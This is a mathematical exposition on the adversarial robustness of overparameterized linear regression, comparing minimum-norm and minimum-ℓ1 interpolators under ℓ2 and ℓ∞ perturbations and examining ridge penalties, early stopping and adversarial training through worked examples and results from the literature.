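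The families with finitely many features are less restrictive. For decay as 1/i with a cutoff at p, Bartlett and colleagues require log p to grow faster than √n but more slowly than n, and Bartlett's slides repeat this. The lower bound on log p looks too strict. Their general formula R_k = r_k(Σ)²/r_k(Σ²) gives about k log²(p/k) for this spectrum, but their calculation omits the factor k. With k restored, R_{k*} is of order n log(p/n), so the lower bound can be relaxed to p growing faster than n. The missing factor probably also explains the n^(3/2) in Hao and Zhang's second example, because the formula without it gives exactly that value.

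The last row describes data with a rapidly decaying spectrum plus a little independent variation in every feature. Bartlett and colleagues consider this a more typical setting for benign overfitting than the fixed infinite spectrum, and the bound with T can improve most on the floor here. With 10,000 observations, a million features and λᵢ = e^(−i) + 10⁻⁸, the critical index is 13, and the noise adds only about 1% of σ² to the standard risk, up to constants. The total variance is about 0.59, so the floor on the squared length is about 17,000σ². The tail sum T is 0.01, so σ²n/T is a million σ². Under an attack of 1% of the typical input length, the floor gives an added error of at least σ², and the tail bound raises this to about 59σ².

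Removing some of the small variation increases the adversarial risk. If ε falls by a factor of 100, the critical index rises only from 13 to 18, so the standard risk hardly changes, but the norm of the fitted coefficient vector grows tenfold.

### The same spectra without noise

If σ² = 0 and the response is linear, the interpolator is a projection of θ, so its norm is at most ‖θ‖₂ for any covariance spectrum. Under the benign conditions its standard risk also tends to zero, so in the limit its adversarial risk under ℓ2 attacks cannot exceed the baseline δ²‖θ‖₂².

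An adversarial risk can be bounded and still be far above the lowest achievable. Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues prove in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) that using a ridge penalty to avoid exact interpolation can considerably lower the adversarial risk on noiseless data, in both linear regression and classification. They study Gaussian features of equal variance, for which the interpolator loses part of the signal.

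For example, with such features, ‖θ‖₂ = 1, γ = 2 and an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5, the noiseless interpolator has an adversarial risk of about 1.02, slightly worse than predicting zero. Halving all of its coefficients lowers the risk to 0.88. The smaller coefficients make ordinary predictions less accurate, but they reduce the effect of the attack by more.

### How far the theorem reaches

Hao and Zhang average both risks over random signs, so each coordinate of θ keeps its size but is positive or negative with equal probability. Averaging removes the cross terms between coordinates from the signal part, which makes that part easier to bound from below. Theorem 1 does not depend on this averaging, because the noise part of the squared length doesn't involve θ, and the upper bound on the standard risk, as Bartlett states it in the slides, holds for any fixed θ. Only the matching lower bound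 in the slides uses random signs.

If the noise terms are independent with light tails, the squared length of the fit is also of the same order as its average for almost every draw of the noise. This is because all but k* of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ are of order T, so no single combination of noise terms dominates the length, as one can when p barely exceeds n.

The fixed attack radius must be interpreted relative to the input length, which the theorem allows to grow with the sample size. In the example with λᵢ = 1/i, an attack of radius 1 is about 3% of the typical input length at 10,000 observations and 0.1% at 100 million. An attack that stays at 1% of the input length adds at least about 0.1 to the risk at the smaller sample size and over 500 at the larger one. This does not make the interpolator worse relative to θ, because the baseline δ²‖θ‖₂² also increases with δ². The ratio between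 their risks still grows as slowly as σ²n/T.

The theorem's conditions also allow the inputs to shrink along every direction, and some of these cases are hardly benign. Suppose all p features have variance 1/p, with p = n² and both ‖θ‖₂ and σ² equal to 1. Then k* = 0, T = 1 and R_{k*} = p, and all of Hao and Zhang's conditions hold. With 10,000 observations, the interpolator's standard risk is about 0.0001. But the true response has a variance of only 10⁻⁸, so predicting zero for every input is 10,000 times more accurate. Bartlett and colleagues exclude this case by scaling the largest eigenvalue to 1, after which r₀/n equals p/n and grows without bound.

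## Attacks that change every feature slightly

An ℓ∞ attack can change every feature by up to δ. The ℓ1 norm of θ̂ determines how much damage the attack does, and two vectors of the same Euclidean length can have very different ℓ1 norms. Rotating the data and the coefficients together can therefore change the damage, so it depends on which axes the features define. The results on ℓ2 attacks do not depend on the axes, because rotation leaves Euclidean lengths unchanged.

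The ℓ1 norm of a coefficient vector equals its ℓ2 norm if only one coefficient is nonzero, and is √p times as large if all p coefficients have the same size. Vectors with random-looking entries come close to this maximum ratio of √p. The mean absolute value of a Gaussian variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so p independent Gaussian entries have an ℓ1 norm of about 0.80√p times their ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ attack of radius δ on such a fit does as much damage as an ℓ2 attack of radius about 0.80δ√p, or 80δ with 10,000 features.

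Hao and Zhang's proof that adversarial risk diverges under ℓ2 attacks therefore extends to ℓ∞ attacks, but ℓ∞ attacks can also cause large errors in a model that has fitted no noise.

### A response spread over many weak features

Ribeiro and Schön show this with an example adapted from a classification problem by Tsipras and colleagues. The response y is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Given y, the p features are independent Gaussians with mean y/√p and variance 1/p. The paper's notation is inconsistent here, but these values give its results. Each feature alone gives only a rough estimate of y, but together they determine it almost exactly when p is large. The mean squared length of the input vector is 2 for every p.

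If a predictor's coefficients all equal 1/√p, each feature contributes y/p plus an independent error. The p contributions sum to y plus an error with variance 1/p, so the test error is 1/p, which vanishes as features are added. The predictor's ℓ2 norm is 1, but its ℓ1 norm is p · 1/√p = √p, so its ℓ∞ adversarial risk is at least δ²p. With 10,000 features and δ = 0.01, the test error is 0.0001 and the ℓ∞ adversarial risk is about 1.02, slightly worse than predicting zero. An ℓ2 attack of the same radius raises the risk only to about 0.0004.

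A different linear predictor would not help much. To recover y without bias, its coefficients must add up to √p, so their ℓ1 norm is at least √p. Nonlinear predictors face a similar problem. If the adversary adds δ to every feature, the new input has exactly the same distribution as an input with response y + δ√p, so no predictor can distinguish the two cases from the input alone. With δ = 0.01 and p = 10,000, the attack has the same effect on the input as increasing the response by 1.

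So the vulnerability here comes from the data rather than the fitting method. Ribeiro and Schön find the same pattern when they estimate the coefficients from a training set with the minimum-norm solution.

### Features of equal variance

When all features are independent with variance 1, the ℓ2 norm of the minimum-norm interpolator shrinks as features are added. Ribeiro and Schön study its ℓ1 norm through the signal part of the fit, Pθ. For Gaussian features, the ℓ2 norm of Pθ is about √(n/p)‖θ‖₂, but its ℓ1 norm stayed near 0.8√n‖θ‖₂ as p grew in 100 simulated projections. They conjecture that the mean ℓ1 norm is c√n‖θ‖₂ for a constant c of about 0.8, and prove that the norm concentrates around its mean.

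The constant can be derived when n is large and p is much larger still. Split Pθ into a part along θ and a part perpendicular to it. The part along θ is about (n/p)θ. The perpendicular part has a random direction and a squared length of about

‖θ‖₂² (n/p)(1 − n/p).

A random direction in many dimensions has nearly Gaussian coordinates. Each of the p coordinates of the perpendicular part therefore has a standard deviation of about ‖θ‖₂√n/p when p is much larger than n, and a mean absolute value of √(2/π) times that. Adding up p of them gives

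‖Pθ‖₁ ≈ √(2/π) · √n ‖θ‖₂ ≈ 0.798√n ‖θ‖₂.

The part along θ adds at most (n/p)‖θ‖₁ ≤ √(n/p) · √n‖θ‖₂, which becomes negligible. Each coefficient shrinks in proportion to 1/p, but there are p of them, so their sum stays the same.

The conjecture cannot hold exactly with one constant for every p. At p = n the projection returns θ itself, whose ℓ1 norm ranges from ‖θ‖₂ to √n‖θ‖₂. At p = 2n, the same calculation gives a constant of about 0.56 if θ has a single nonzero entry and 0.82 if all its entries have equal size.

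The noise part of the fit also has a random direction. When p is much larger than n, combining the two parts gives

‖θ̂‖₁ ≈ √(2n(‖θ‖₂² + σ²)/π).

Zhang and Louis (2025) derive the same dependence on n, ‖θ‖₂ and σ, up to constants, in *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*. Their result holds when the features are Gaussian, p/n tends to a limit above 1, and enough of the true coefficients are zero.

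The table continues the earlier example with n = 300, ‖θ‖₂² = 2 and σ² = 1. Here θ has a single nonzero entry, and the attack has ℓ∞ radius 0.1.

| γ | ℓ2 norm of θ̂ | ℓ1 norm of θ̂ | ℓ∞ adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.4 | 47 | 57 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 25 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 24 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 24 | 13.1 |

Beyond γ = 2, adding features gives almost no further protection. The true coefficients have an ℓ∞ adversarial risk of 0.02 here, and predicting zero has a risk of 2.

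About two thirds of the squared ℓ1 norm at large γ comes from the signal, so removing the noise would not make this fit robust. The noiseless interpolator has an ℓ1 norm of about 0.8√n‖θ‖₂, or 14 times the ℓ1 norm of θ. A noiseless fit can be far more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks than θ even when overfitting is benign. In the running example with 5 informative features, ten million weak ones and 10,000 observations, the noiseless fit has almost exactly the same ℓ2 norm as θ. Its weak coefficients have a combined ℓ2 norm of 0.1 but an ℓ1 norm of about 250, while the ℓ1 norm of θ is at most 2.2.

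### Twenty hidden factors

With features of equal variance, overparameterized fits are inaccurate to begin with, and Ribeiro and Schön acknowledge that one could dismiss their weakness under attack for that reason. They therefore turn to a model in which accuracy keeps improving as features are added. Each observation has 20 hidden factors, independent Gaussians with variance 1, in a vector z. The model never sees z. It sees p features

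x = Wz + u,

where u is independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every feature. The columns of the p × 20 matrix W are perpendicular, and each has squared length p/20, so the factors account for half of the total variance at every p. The response is y = aᵀz + ξ, where a holds the coefficients of the factors and ξ has variance 0.1. The experiment uses 200 observations, an attack radius of 0.1 and ten repetitions for each p.

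Ribeiro and Schön run the experiment with two scalings of the features. Dividing the features by √p keeps each input's Euclidean length constant as p grows, and dividing them by √(log p) keeps each input's largest entry roughly constant.

In the overparameterized range, the test error falls steadily as the number of features p grows and ends up well below its values for p < n. The ℓ2 adversarial risk also falls under both scalings. The ℓ∞ adversarial risk grows linearly with p when the Euclidean length is constant, but stays nearly flat when the largest entry is constant.

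A short calculation explains all of these curves. As p grows, the noise vectors u of different observations become nearly perpendicular, and

XXᵀ ≈ (p/20)(ZZᵀ + 20I),

where the rows of Z are the hidden factors of the training observations. The minimum-norm interpolator then makes the same predictions as ridge regression on the 20 hidden factors with a penalty of 20. This is the mechanism by which weak features act as a ridge penalty, except that here the model recovers the factors from the features. If ‖a‖₂ = 1, which the rest of this calculation assumes, the standard risk tends to about 0.02. Measured against the noisy response, as in the experiment, the test error tends to 0.12.

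Before any rescaling, the squared ℓ2 norm of the fit is about 36/p. If W distributes the factors evenly over the features, the ℓ1 norm is about √(2p/π) times the ℓ2 norm, or 4.8, for every large p. Rescaling multiplies the coefficients by √p or √(log p), so the attack adds at least the following amounts to the risk:

| Attack of radius 0.1 | Constant Euclidean length | Constant largest entry |
|---|---|---|
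| ℓ2 | 0.36 | 0.36 (log p)/p |
| ℓ∞ | 0.23p | 0.23 log p |

The nearly flat curve rises from about 1.6 at 1,000 features to 2.1 at 10,000. The other ℓ∞ entry reaches 2,300 at 10,000 features, although the variance of the response is only 1.1.

Fitting noise accounts for only half of these amounts. The best linear predictor of y from the features, which fits no noise, has an ℓ1 norm of about 3.6 before rescaling. When the inputs are rescaled to constant Euclidean length, its ℓ∞ adversarial risk therefore also grows linearly, as 0.13p. As in the weak-feature example, the growth with p comes mostly from how the data and the attack scale.

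### When the attack exceeds the features' own spread

The attack in this experiment is arguably not small. When the feature vector's Euclidean length is held constant, a typical feature has a standard deviation of √(2/p), which falls below the attack radius of 0.1 once p exceeds 200. The experiment has 200 observations, so throughout the overparameterized range the adversary can move every feature by more than its standard deviation. At 10,000 features, the radius is about seven standard deviations.

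Ribeiro and Schön themselves write that the most pathological results arise from a mismatch, when the radius of an ℓ∞ attack is proportional to the Euclidean length of the inputs. They add that influential examples in the literature, including that of Tsipras and colleagues, contain the same mismatch, often hidden in the argument. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) describes a related mismatch between the attack and the fitting method. When an ℓ∞ attack is applied to an interpolator that minimises the ℓ2 norm, the paper's upper bound on the damage contains a factor of √p.

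The objection holds fully in the weak-feature example when the attack is measured against the spread of the features. Each feature has standard deviation √(2/p), so an attack that changes every feature by a fraction ρ of this has size δ = ρ√(2/p) and shifts the prediction by δ√p = ρ√2. This shift does not depend on the number of features p. At ρ = 1% it is 0.014, so the predictor is robust to attacks of this kind.

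It fails for the model with few informative and many weak features, whose weak coefficients θ̂_J = X_Jᵀr/λ store the training noise. The residual vector r has length of about σ√n, and each of the d_J weak features has standard deviation √(λ/d_J), where λ is their total variance. Each weak coefficient is therefore nearly Gaussian with standard deviation

√(λ/d_J) · σ√n/λ = σ√(n/(λd_J)).

Adding up the absolute values of d_J such coefficients gives

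‖θ̂_J‖₁ ≈ σ√(2nd_J/(πλ)).

With a radius of ρ standard deviations of a weak feature, δ = ρ√(λ/d_J), the shift in the prediction is

δ‖θ̂_J‖₁ ≈ ρσ√(2n/π).

λ and d_J cancel. With 10,000 observations, an attack that changes each feature by 1% of a weak feature's standard deviation shifts the interpolator's prediction by 0.80σ, but shifts the prediction made with the true coefficients by less than 0.0001.

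This attack has a Euclidean length of ρ√λ = 0.1, equal to the radius of the ℓ2 attack in the earlier calculations, which shifted the prediction by about σ. The ℓ∞ attack produces 80% of that shift, and the adversary only needs to know the signs of the coefficients.

The next table shows the results of the 1% test for all four models, with the settings above and p much larger than n. The unit in the last row is the standard deviation of a weak feature.

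| Model | Observations | Shift in the fit's prediction | Shift with the best or true coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response spread over weak features | none (known coefficients) | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Twenty hidden factors | 200 | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| Equal variance, one informative feature | 300 | 0.24 | 0.014 |
| Few informative, many weak features | 10,000 | 0.80 | below 0.0001 |

None of these shifts depends on p, but the noise makes every interpolator's shift grow as √n. With 10,000 observations instead of 200, the hidden-factor fit would shift by about 0.36, while the best coefficients would still shift by 0.050. The mismatch therefore causes the unlimited growth with the number of features, but not the growth with the number of observations.

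### The exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm

The minimum-norm interpolator minimises the wrong norm for an ℓ∞ attack, so another exact fit might do better. The natural candidate is the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator, or basis pursuit, the solution of Xb = y whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. A linear program finds it, and there is always a minimum-ℓ1 solution with at most n nonzero coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues show that training against ℓ∞ attacks also produces this interpolator when the training radius is small enough.

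For Gaussian features of variance 1, a short argument limits what any exact fit can achieve. If Xb = y, Hölder's inequality gives

εᵀy = εᵀXb ≤ ‖Xᵀε‖_∞ ‖b‖₁.

The left side is about σ²n, because the noise is almost uncorrelated with the signal. Given the noise, each entry of Xᵀε is Gaussian with a standard deviation of about σ√n, and the largest of p such entries is at most about σ√(2n log p). Every interpolator therefore has

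‖b‖₁ ≥ about σ√(n/(2 log p)).

More features lower this floor, but only logarithmically, while more observations raise it as √n.

*Tight bounds for minimum ℓ1-norm interpolation of noisy data* (Wang, Donhauser and Yang, 2021) shows that an exact fit can come close to it. When p is much larger than n, the smallest ℓ1 norm that fits pure noise is about σ√(n/(2 log(p/n))). With 1,000 features per observation, this norm is 0.27σ√n, while the ℓ1 norm of the minimum-ℓ2 fit is 0.80σ√n. With a million features per observation, the smallest norm falls only to 0.19σ√n.

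The minimum-ℓ1 interpolator also preserves a sparse signal, meaning one with few nonzero coefficients. Wang and colleagues prove that its standard risk for such a signal is about σ²/log(p/n) when the features are Gaussian with equal variance and p grows faster than n but not exponentially. Benign overfitting is therefore possible in a setting where the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator loses nearly the whole signal. This result disproved a conjecture that minimum-ℓ1 interpolation of noisy data could not be consistent. However, the risk falls very slowly as p/n grows, and is still about 14% of σ² at 1,000 features per observation.

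Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off between learning structure and absorbing noise. If θ = 0, the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator has the lower risk because it spreads the noise over all p coefficients, while the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator uses at most n. In simulations with n = 400, p = 20,000 and θ = (1, 0, …, 0), the risk of the minimum-ℓ1 fit rises with σ² as predicted, but the risk of the minimum-ℓ2 fit hardly changes. According to the formulas, the minimum-ℓ1 fit is more accurate in this setting as long as σ² is below about 4.

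Under ℓ∞ attacks, the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator has a large advantage when the signal is sparse. In the equal-variance example at γ = 100, the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator has an ℓ1 norm of 24 and an adversarial risk of 13.1 at δ = 0.1. Adding the noise fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm to θ gives an interpolator with an ℓ1 norm of at most about 7.1, so the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator's norm is no larger than that. The minimum-ℓ1 interpolator has a standard risk of about 0.22 and an adversarial risk of at most about 1.3. This adversarial risk is a tenth of the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator's and lower than that of predicting zero, but still about 60 times that of the true coefficients.

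*Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias* (2022) reports that, on synthetic and real data, minimising an ℓ_s norm with 1 < s < 2 gives more accurate exact fits than minimising the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ1 norms of these fits are less well understood. Zhang and Louis predict that for s < 1.5 the ℓ1 norm levels off as n grows in proportion to p. This cannot be right for a fixed noise level, because the floor on the ℓ1 norm keeps rising as √(n/log p). The conflict would be hard to see in their plots, because their experiments have little noise (σ = 0.1) and 50,000 features, which puts the floor at only about 1 for 2,000 observations.

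The September 2026 paper by Barzilai and Shamir treats other norms in a common framework, again with a few informative features and many that absorb noise. Let κ be the mean size of an input's weak part, measured in the norm that limits the attack. They show that the smallest weak coefficients that fit the noise, measured in the dual norm, have size of about

σ√n/κ.

For ℓ2 attacks, κ is about √λ, which gives σ√(n/λ). For ℓ∞ attacks on Gaussian features, κ is the typical largest weak entry, which gives the floor with log p. If the attack radius δ is a fraction ρ of κ, δ times this norm is ρσ√n in every case. ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks are therefore equally dangerous once the attack, the fitting method and the input scale all use matching norms. This agrees with experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, who match the norms, set the test radius to 1% of the mean input norm and find that robustness improves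 with p. This formula implies that the improvement must stop at a level that depends on n.

Barzilai and Shamir prove that minimum-norm interpolation can be benign for every ℓ_s norm with s > 1, without assuming Gaussian features. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* had established consistency for the ℓ1 norm when the features are Gaussian with suitable covariances, and Barzilai and Shamir show that the Gaussian assumption cannot simply be dropped. In their counterexample, the features have random signs. One feature equals ±1, and more than 2n·2ⁿ others equal ±a for some a < 1, where n is the sample size. The true coefficients are all zero. For a suitable noise distribution of variance σ², the standard risk of the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator is then at least σ²(log n)/9 with probability at least 1/5, a bound that grows with n.

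The reason is that with so many features, every possible pattern of n signs very probably appears among the weak columns of X. The smallest ℓ1 norm needed to fit a residual vector r is then exactly max|rᵢ|/s, whereas with Gaussian features it is proportional to the Euclidean length of r. The interpolator's coefficient on the strong feature is therefore set to reduce the largest residual instead of the average one, and a few extreme noise terms can pull it far from zero.

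This failure requires the number of features to grow exponentially in n. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, random-sign features follow the Gaussian rate closely, but with 400 observations the construction would need more than 2⁴⁰⁰ features. Barzilai and Shamir also plot an example of ordinary size, where the minimum-ℓ1 fit is clearly worse than the minimum-ℓ2 fit with 75 observations and 2,000 strongly dependent cosine features.

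The random-sign example also reverses the usual relation between accuracy and robustness. The weak features alone can fit the noise with an ℓ1 norm of max|εᵢ|/s, so the interpolator's ℓ1 norm is at most that large. An ℓ∞ attack of size δ = ρs, or ρ standard deviations of a weak feature, therefore shifts the prediction by at most ρ max|εᵢ|. At ρ = 1%, the shift is at most a hundredth of the largest noise term, yet the model's error on unaltered inputs can exceed σ.

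## Ridge penalties, early stopping and adversarial training

Every exact fit to noisy data has to store the noise in its coefficients. A fit that leaves some of the noise unexplained can be shorter and therefore more robust, but it may also lose some of the signal. Ridge regression makes this exchange adjustable. It minimises

‖y − Xb‖² + ν‖b‖₂²

for a penalty ν > 0. The solution is θ̂_ν = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + νI)⁻¹y, and as ν goes to zero it becomes the minimum-norm interpolator, θ̂₀. If μ₁, …, μₙ are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, the penalty changes the noise part of the expected squared length from σ² Σᵢ 1/μᵢ to

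σ² Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + ν)².

No term in this sum can exceed 1/(4ν), so the noise part is at most σ²n/(4ν) for any training inputs, even nearly identical ones.

In the earlier example with two nearly parallel inputs, a small penalty of ν = 0.1 reduces the length of the fit from 7.1 to 1.15 and the squared error under an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.1 from 0.52 to 0.028. However, the prediction for the unaltered input drops from 0.995 to 0.948, further from the true response of 1.

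### Hao and Zhang's trade-off theorem

Hao and Zhang ask whether some penalty can always rescue a benign interpolator in this way. Their Theorem 2 keeps the assumptions of Theorem 1, namely benign overfitting and a noise variance much larger than T/n, and adds a further condition described below. It then states that for every ridge penalty and every ℓ2 attack radius δ > 0,

R(θ̂_ν) / (‖θ‖₂² R(θ̂₀)) + R_adv(θ̂_ν)/δ² → ∞

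in probability. The first term compares the standard risk of the ridge fit with that of the interpolator. If the adversarial risk stays bounded, this ratio must grow without limit (for fixed ‖θ‖₂), so the ridge fit's standard risk must shrink more slowly than the interpolator's. The sentence after the theorem in the paper has the ratio tending to infinity where it must mean that the ratio stays bounded.

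The added condition has three parts. With M for the larger of k*/n and n/R_{k*}, define

s_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢθᵢ²)(Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / (‖θ‖₂² λ_{k+1}²),

and let w* be the smallest k with s_k ≥ n√M.

- The index w* must be below k*. This rules out variances or true coefficients that fall off too quickly.
- A penalty far above the tail's own level must lose far more of the signal than the interpolator does, by a factor that grows without bound.
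- The noise must be weak enough that a penalty of nλ_{w*} would remove almost all of it from the coefficients.

The proof treats three ranges of the penalty. When ν ≤ T, the penalty has little effect because the covariance tail already acts like a penalty of size T, and adding ν at most doubles it. The adversarial risk is therefore still at least of order δ²σ²n/T. When ν ≥ nλ₁, the penalty shrinks even the coefficient of the strongest direction by about half or more, so the standard risk is at least a constant fraction of the risk of predicting zero.

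Between these extremes, increasing the penalty shortens the coefficient vector but loses more of the signal. For penalties up to nλ_{w*}, Hao and Zhang show that the product of the error from lost signal and the squared length of the coefficient vector is at least of order σ²‖θ‖₂²√M. A coefficient vector of bounded length therefore has a standard risk of at least order √M when σ² and ‖θ‖₂ are fixed. Noise adds a much smaller amount, about σ²M, to the interpolator's standard risk. For intermediate penalties above nλ_{w*}, the lost signal alone makes the ratio diverge.

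But M tends to zero when overfitting is benign, and so does √M. The theorem therefore rules out a fit that has both the interpolator's convergence rate and a bounded adversarial risk, but it does not rule out a fit for which both risks are small. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that, under suitable conditions, no penalty makes both risks small.

### A penalty that makes both risks small

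The model with a few informative and many weak features provides a counterexample to the stronger reading. Its weak features already act as a ridge penalty of λ, their total variance. An explicit penalty ν raises the effective penalty on the informative coefficients to λ + ν. It also stops the weak coefficients from absorbing everything the informative ones leave over. They now fit only a fraction λ/(λ + ν) of each residual, so the noise they store has squared length

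σ²λn/(λ + ν)².

The running example has n = 10,000, λ = 100, σ = ‖θ‖₂ = 1, five informative features and ten million weak ones. With ν = n^0.8 ≈ 1,585, the squared length of the stored noise falls from about 100 to 0.35. The squared error from shrinking the signal rises from about 0.0001 to 0.02. The table gives the total risks for an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.1.

| Penalty ν | Standard risk | Squared length of the fit | Adversarial risk |
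|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 101 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.0011 | 26 | 0.29 |
| 900 | 0.009 | 1.8 | 0.047 |
| 1,585 | 0.021 | 1.1 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A penalty of 100, the first step down the table, halves the noise that the weak coefficients store and so lowers both risks. Beyond that, there is a trade-off between the two. The adversarial risk is lowest at a penalty of about 900, where it is less than a twentieth of the interpolator's and about five times that of the true coefficients, 0.01. Raising λ instead could lower the adversarial risk only to about 0.15.

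By the same calculation, as n grows, the stored noise vanishes if ν is much larger than √(λn), and the penalty barely shrinks the signal if ν is much smaller than n. Some penalties meet both conditions whenever λ/n → 0, since √(λn) is then much smaller than n. For these penalties, the standard risk tends to zero and the adversarial risk tends to the baseline δ²‖θ‖₂². With n = 10⁶, λ = √n and ν = n^0.8, the standard risk is 0.0036 and the adversarial risk is 0.025.

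Strictly speaking, the running example does not meet the theorem's conditions. With very many weak features, the requirement on w* becomes

d_S + λ ≥ √(n d_S),

where d_S is the number of informative features. With five of them, the left side is 105 and the right side is 224. With a single informative feature the requirement just holds, at 101 against 100, and the other two parts hold as well if λ₀, which the paper leaves undefined, is read as λ₁. Both risks can still be made small in that case, so the failed condition is not what makes the example work.

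The theorem's conclusion about rates holds here even with five informative features. If λ = √n, keeping the fit's length bounded requires a penalty of at least order √(λn). The signal lost to this penalty adds about λ/n = 1/√n to the standard risk, while the interpolator's standard risk is of order 1/n in the limit of many weak features.

However, the conclusion also fails if λ stays constant as n grows, because λ/n is of the same order as the interpolator's risk. With λ = 1 and 10,000 observations, the interpolator has an adversarial risk of about 100 in the limit of many weak features. A penalty of 100 reduces this to 0.026 and raises the standard risk only from 0.0005 to 0.0006.

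Even where the theorem applies, keeping the adversarial risk bounded can increase the standard risk only modestly. In Hao and Zhang's first example, with λᵢ = i^−(1+1/√n) and σ² = n^(−1/4), a penalty of n^(5/8) is enough to keep the adversarial risk bounded. Apart from logarithmic factors, the standard risk then falls as n^(−3/8), compared with n^(−1/2) for the interpolator, so it is larger by a factor of n^(1/8), or about 10 at 100 million observations.

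The theorem also covers only ridge fits. Hao and Zhang point out that if the variances or the true coefficients drop quickly, a model that uses only the leading directions can be both accurate and robust. They add that the right cut-off is hard to choose because the covariance is usually unknown. In the running example, deleting the interpolator's weak coefficients lowers both risks further than any ridge penalty can.

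### Stopping gradient descent early

On its way to the minimum-norm interpolator, gradient descent fits high-variance directions first. Let t be the number of steps times their size, for small steps on half the mean squared error. By time t, gradient descent has fitted a fraction

1 − e^(−tμ/n)

of the component of y along an eigenvector of XXᵀ with eigenvalue μ. Ridge regression fits a fraction μ/(μ + ν). Both fit large eigenvalues better than small ones, and setting ν = n/t makes them roughly comparable.

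Early stopping and ridge regression differ in how quickly the remaining error disappears. In the running example, the informative features produce five eigenvalues of about 10,000, and the rest are about 100. At t = 5, gradient descent has learned over 99% of what the interpolator learns about the informative coefficients but has fitted only 5% of the noise. The standard risk is 0.0008, half the interpolator's, and the adversarial risk is 0.018. To fit so little of the noise, ridge regression would need a penalty of about 1,950, which would shrink the informative coefficients by 17%.

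In this model, early stopping avoids the trade-off that Theorem 2 establishes for ridge regression. With λ = √n and t = log n, the standard risk falls at the interpolator's rate and the adversarial risk tends to the baseline. This advantage depends on the wide gap between the two groups of eigenvalues, because no stopping time separates signal from noise as cleanly when the eigenvalues decline gradually.

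Scetbon and Dohmatob prove a guarantee for early stopping with Gaussian features of any covariance, but they assume unlimited training data, so noise plays no part. Gradient descent passes through the vectors (I − e^(−tΣ))θ on its way to θ. For every ℓ2 attack radius, some point on this path has an adversarial risk within a factor of 1.6862 of the lowest that any linear model can achieve. The proof compares each point on the path with the ridge solution whose penalty is proportional to 1/t, because Xing and colleagues had shown that the most robust linear model under ℓ2 attacks is a ridge solution. When all features have variance 1, the best stopping point is exactly optimal.

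The guarantee fails for attacks that can change some features much more cheaply than others. Scetbon and Dohmatob give an example with two independent features of variance 1, true coefficients (1/√m, 1), and an attack limited by

Δ₁²/m + mΔ₂² ≤ δ².

With m = 100 and δ = 1, the adversary can move the first feature by 10 but the second by only 0.1. A robust model should ignore the first feature, which matters little for the response. The coefficients (0, 1) have an adversarial risk of 0.036. Gradient descent cannot reach them because the features have equal variances, so it learns both coefficients at the same relative speed. The lowest adversarial risk it achieves at any stopping time is 0.91. As m grows, the ratio of this risk to that of (0, 1) goes to infinity.

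Giving each feature its own learning rate, matched to the attack, restores the factor of 1.6862. For norms where suitable learning rates are hard to find, Scetbon and Dohmatob propose estimating θ and Σ, then using the estimates to minimise (√R + δ‖b‖_q)². Apart from estimation error, the resulting adversarial risk is within a factor of 1.1124 of optimal for any attack norm. For ℓ∞ attacks on uncorrelated features, this method moves every coefficient towards zero by an amount inversely proportional to the feature's variance, and sets to zero any that would cross it.

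### Trade-offs that more data cannot remove

In the weak-feature model, the two risks conflict because θ is estimated from noisy data. Other trade-offs exist even for a model built with full knowledge of the distribution.

Javanmard and colleagues calculate the best possible combinations of standard and adversarial risk for Gaussian features of variance 1 under ℓ2 attacks. Every optimal predictor is a shrunken copy of the true coefficients θ. For example, if ‖θ‖₂ = σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, θ itself has a standard risk of 1, including σ², and an adversarial risk of 2.05. The most robust predictor is about 0.52θ, which has a standard risk of 1.23 and an adversarial risk of 1.76.

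This trade-off arises because Javanmard and colleagues measure errors against the noisy response, which enlarges the cross term in the adversarial risk. When errors are measured against the noiseless response, there is no trade-off at δ = 0.5, because θ is itself the most robust predictor for radii up to 0.80.

Dohmatob and Scetbon extend the analysis to any covariance and attack norm, up to constant factors. For a given limit on the standard risk, they find the most robust model by minimising the standard risk plus a weighted penalty on the squared dual norm. The weight never needs to exceed δ². If the limit is loose enough to allow the model with weight δ², imposing the limit does not reduce robustness.

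When the spectrum and the coefficients follow power laws, λᵢ ∝ i^(−β) with β > 1 and θᵢ² ∝ i^(−a), the effect of ℓ2 attacks depends on a. If a > 1, ‖θ‖₂ stays finite as features are added, and accurate models are also robust. If a ≤ 1, ‖θ‖₂ diverges and every sufficiently accurate model becomes vulnerable, although less accurate models can resist the same attack. Hao and Zhang's theorems concern targets with finite ‖θ‖₂, so their trade-off has a different cause.

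Rules derived for unlimited data can prescribe too small a penalty when a model is fitted to noisy data. In the running example, a penalty of δ² per observation gives ν = nδ² = 100 and an adversarial risk of 0.29. The best penalty is nine times as large because it must also suppress the stored noise.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds the attack into the fitting procedure. For linear regression it minimises the average worst-case squared error on the training data,

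(1/n) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − xᵢᵀb| + δ_train‖b‖_q)²,

where δ_train is the attack radius during training. Ribeiro and Schön note that this is a convex problem, which standard software can solve.

One might expect even a small training radius to bring some protection. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that below a threshold it brings none: the interpolator with the smallest dual norm still minimises the objective. For ℓ2 attacks this is the ordinary minimum-norm interpolator, and the threshold is

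‖θ̂₀‖₂ / (n · maxᵢ |aᵢ|),  where a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

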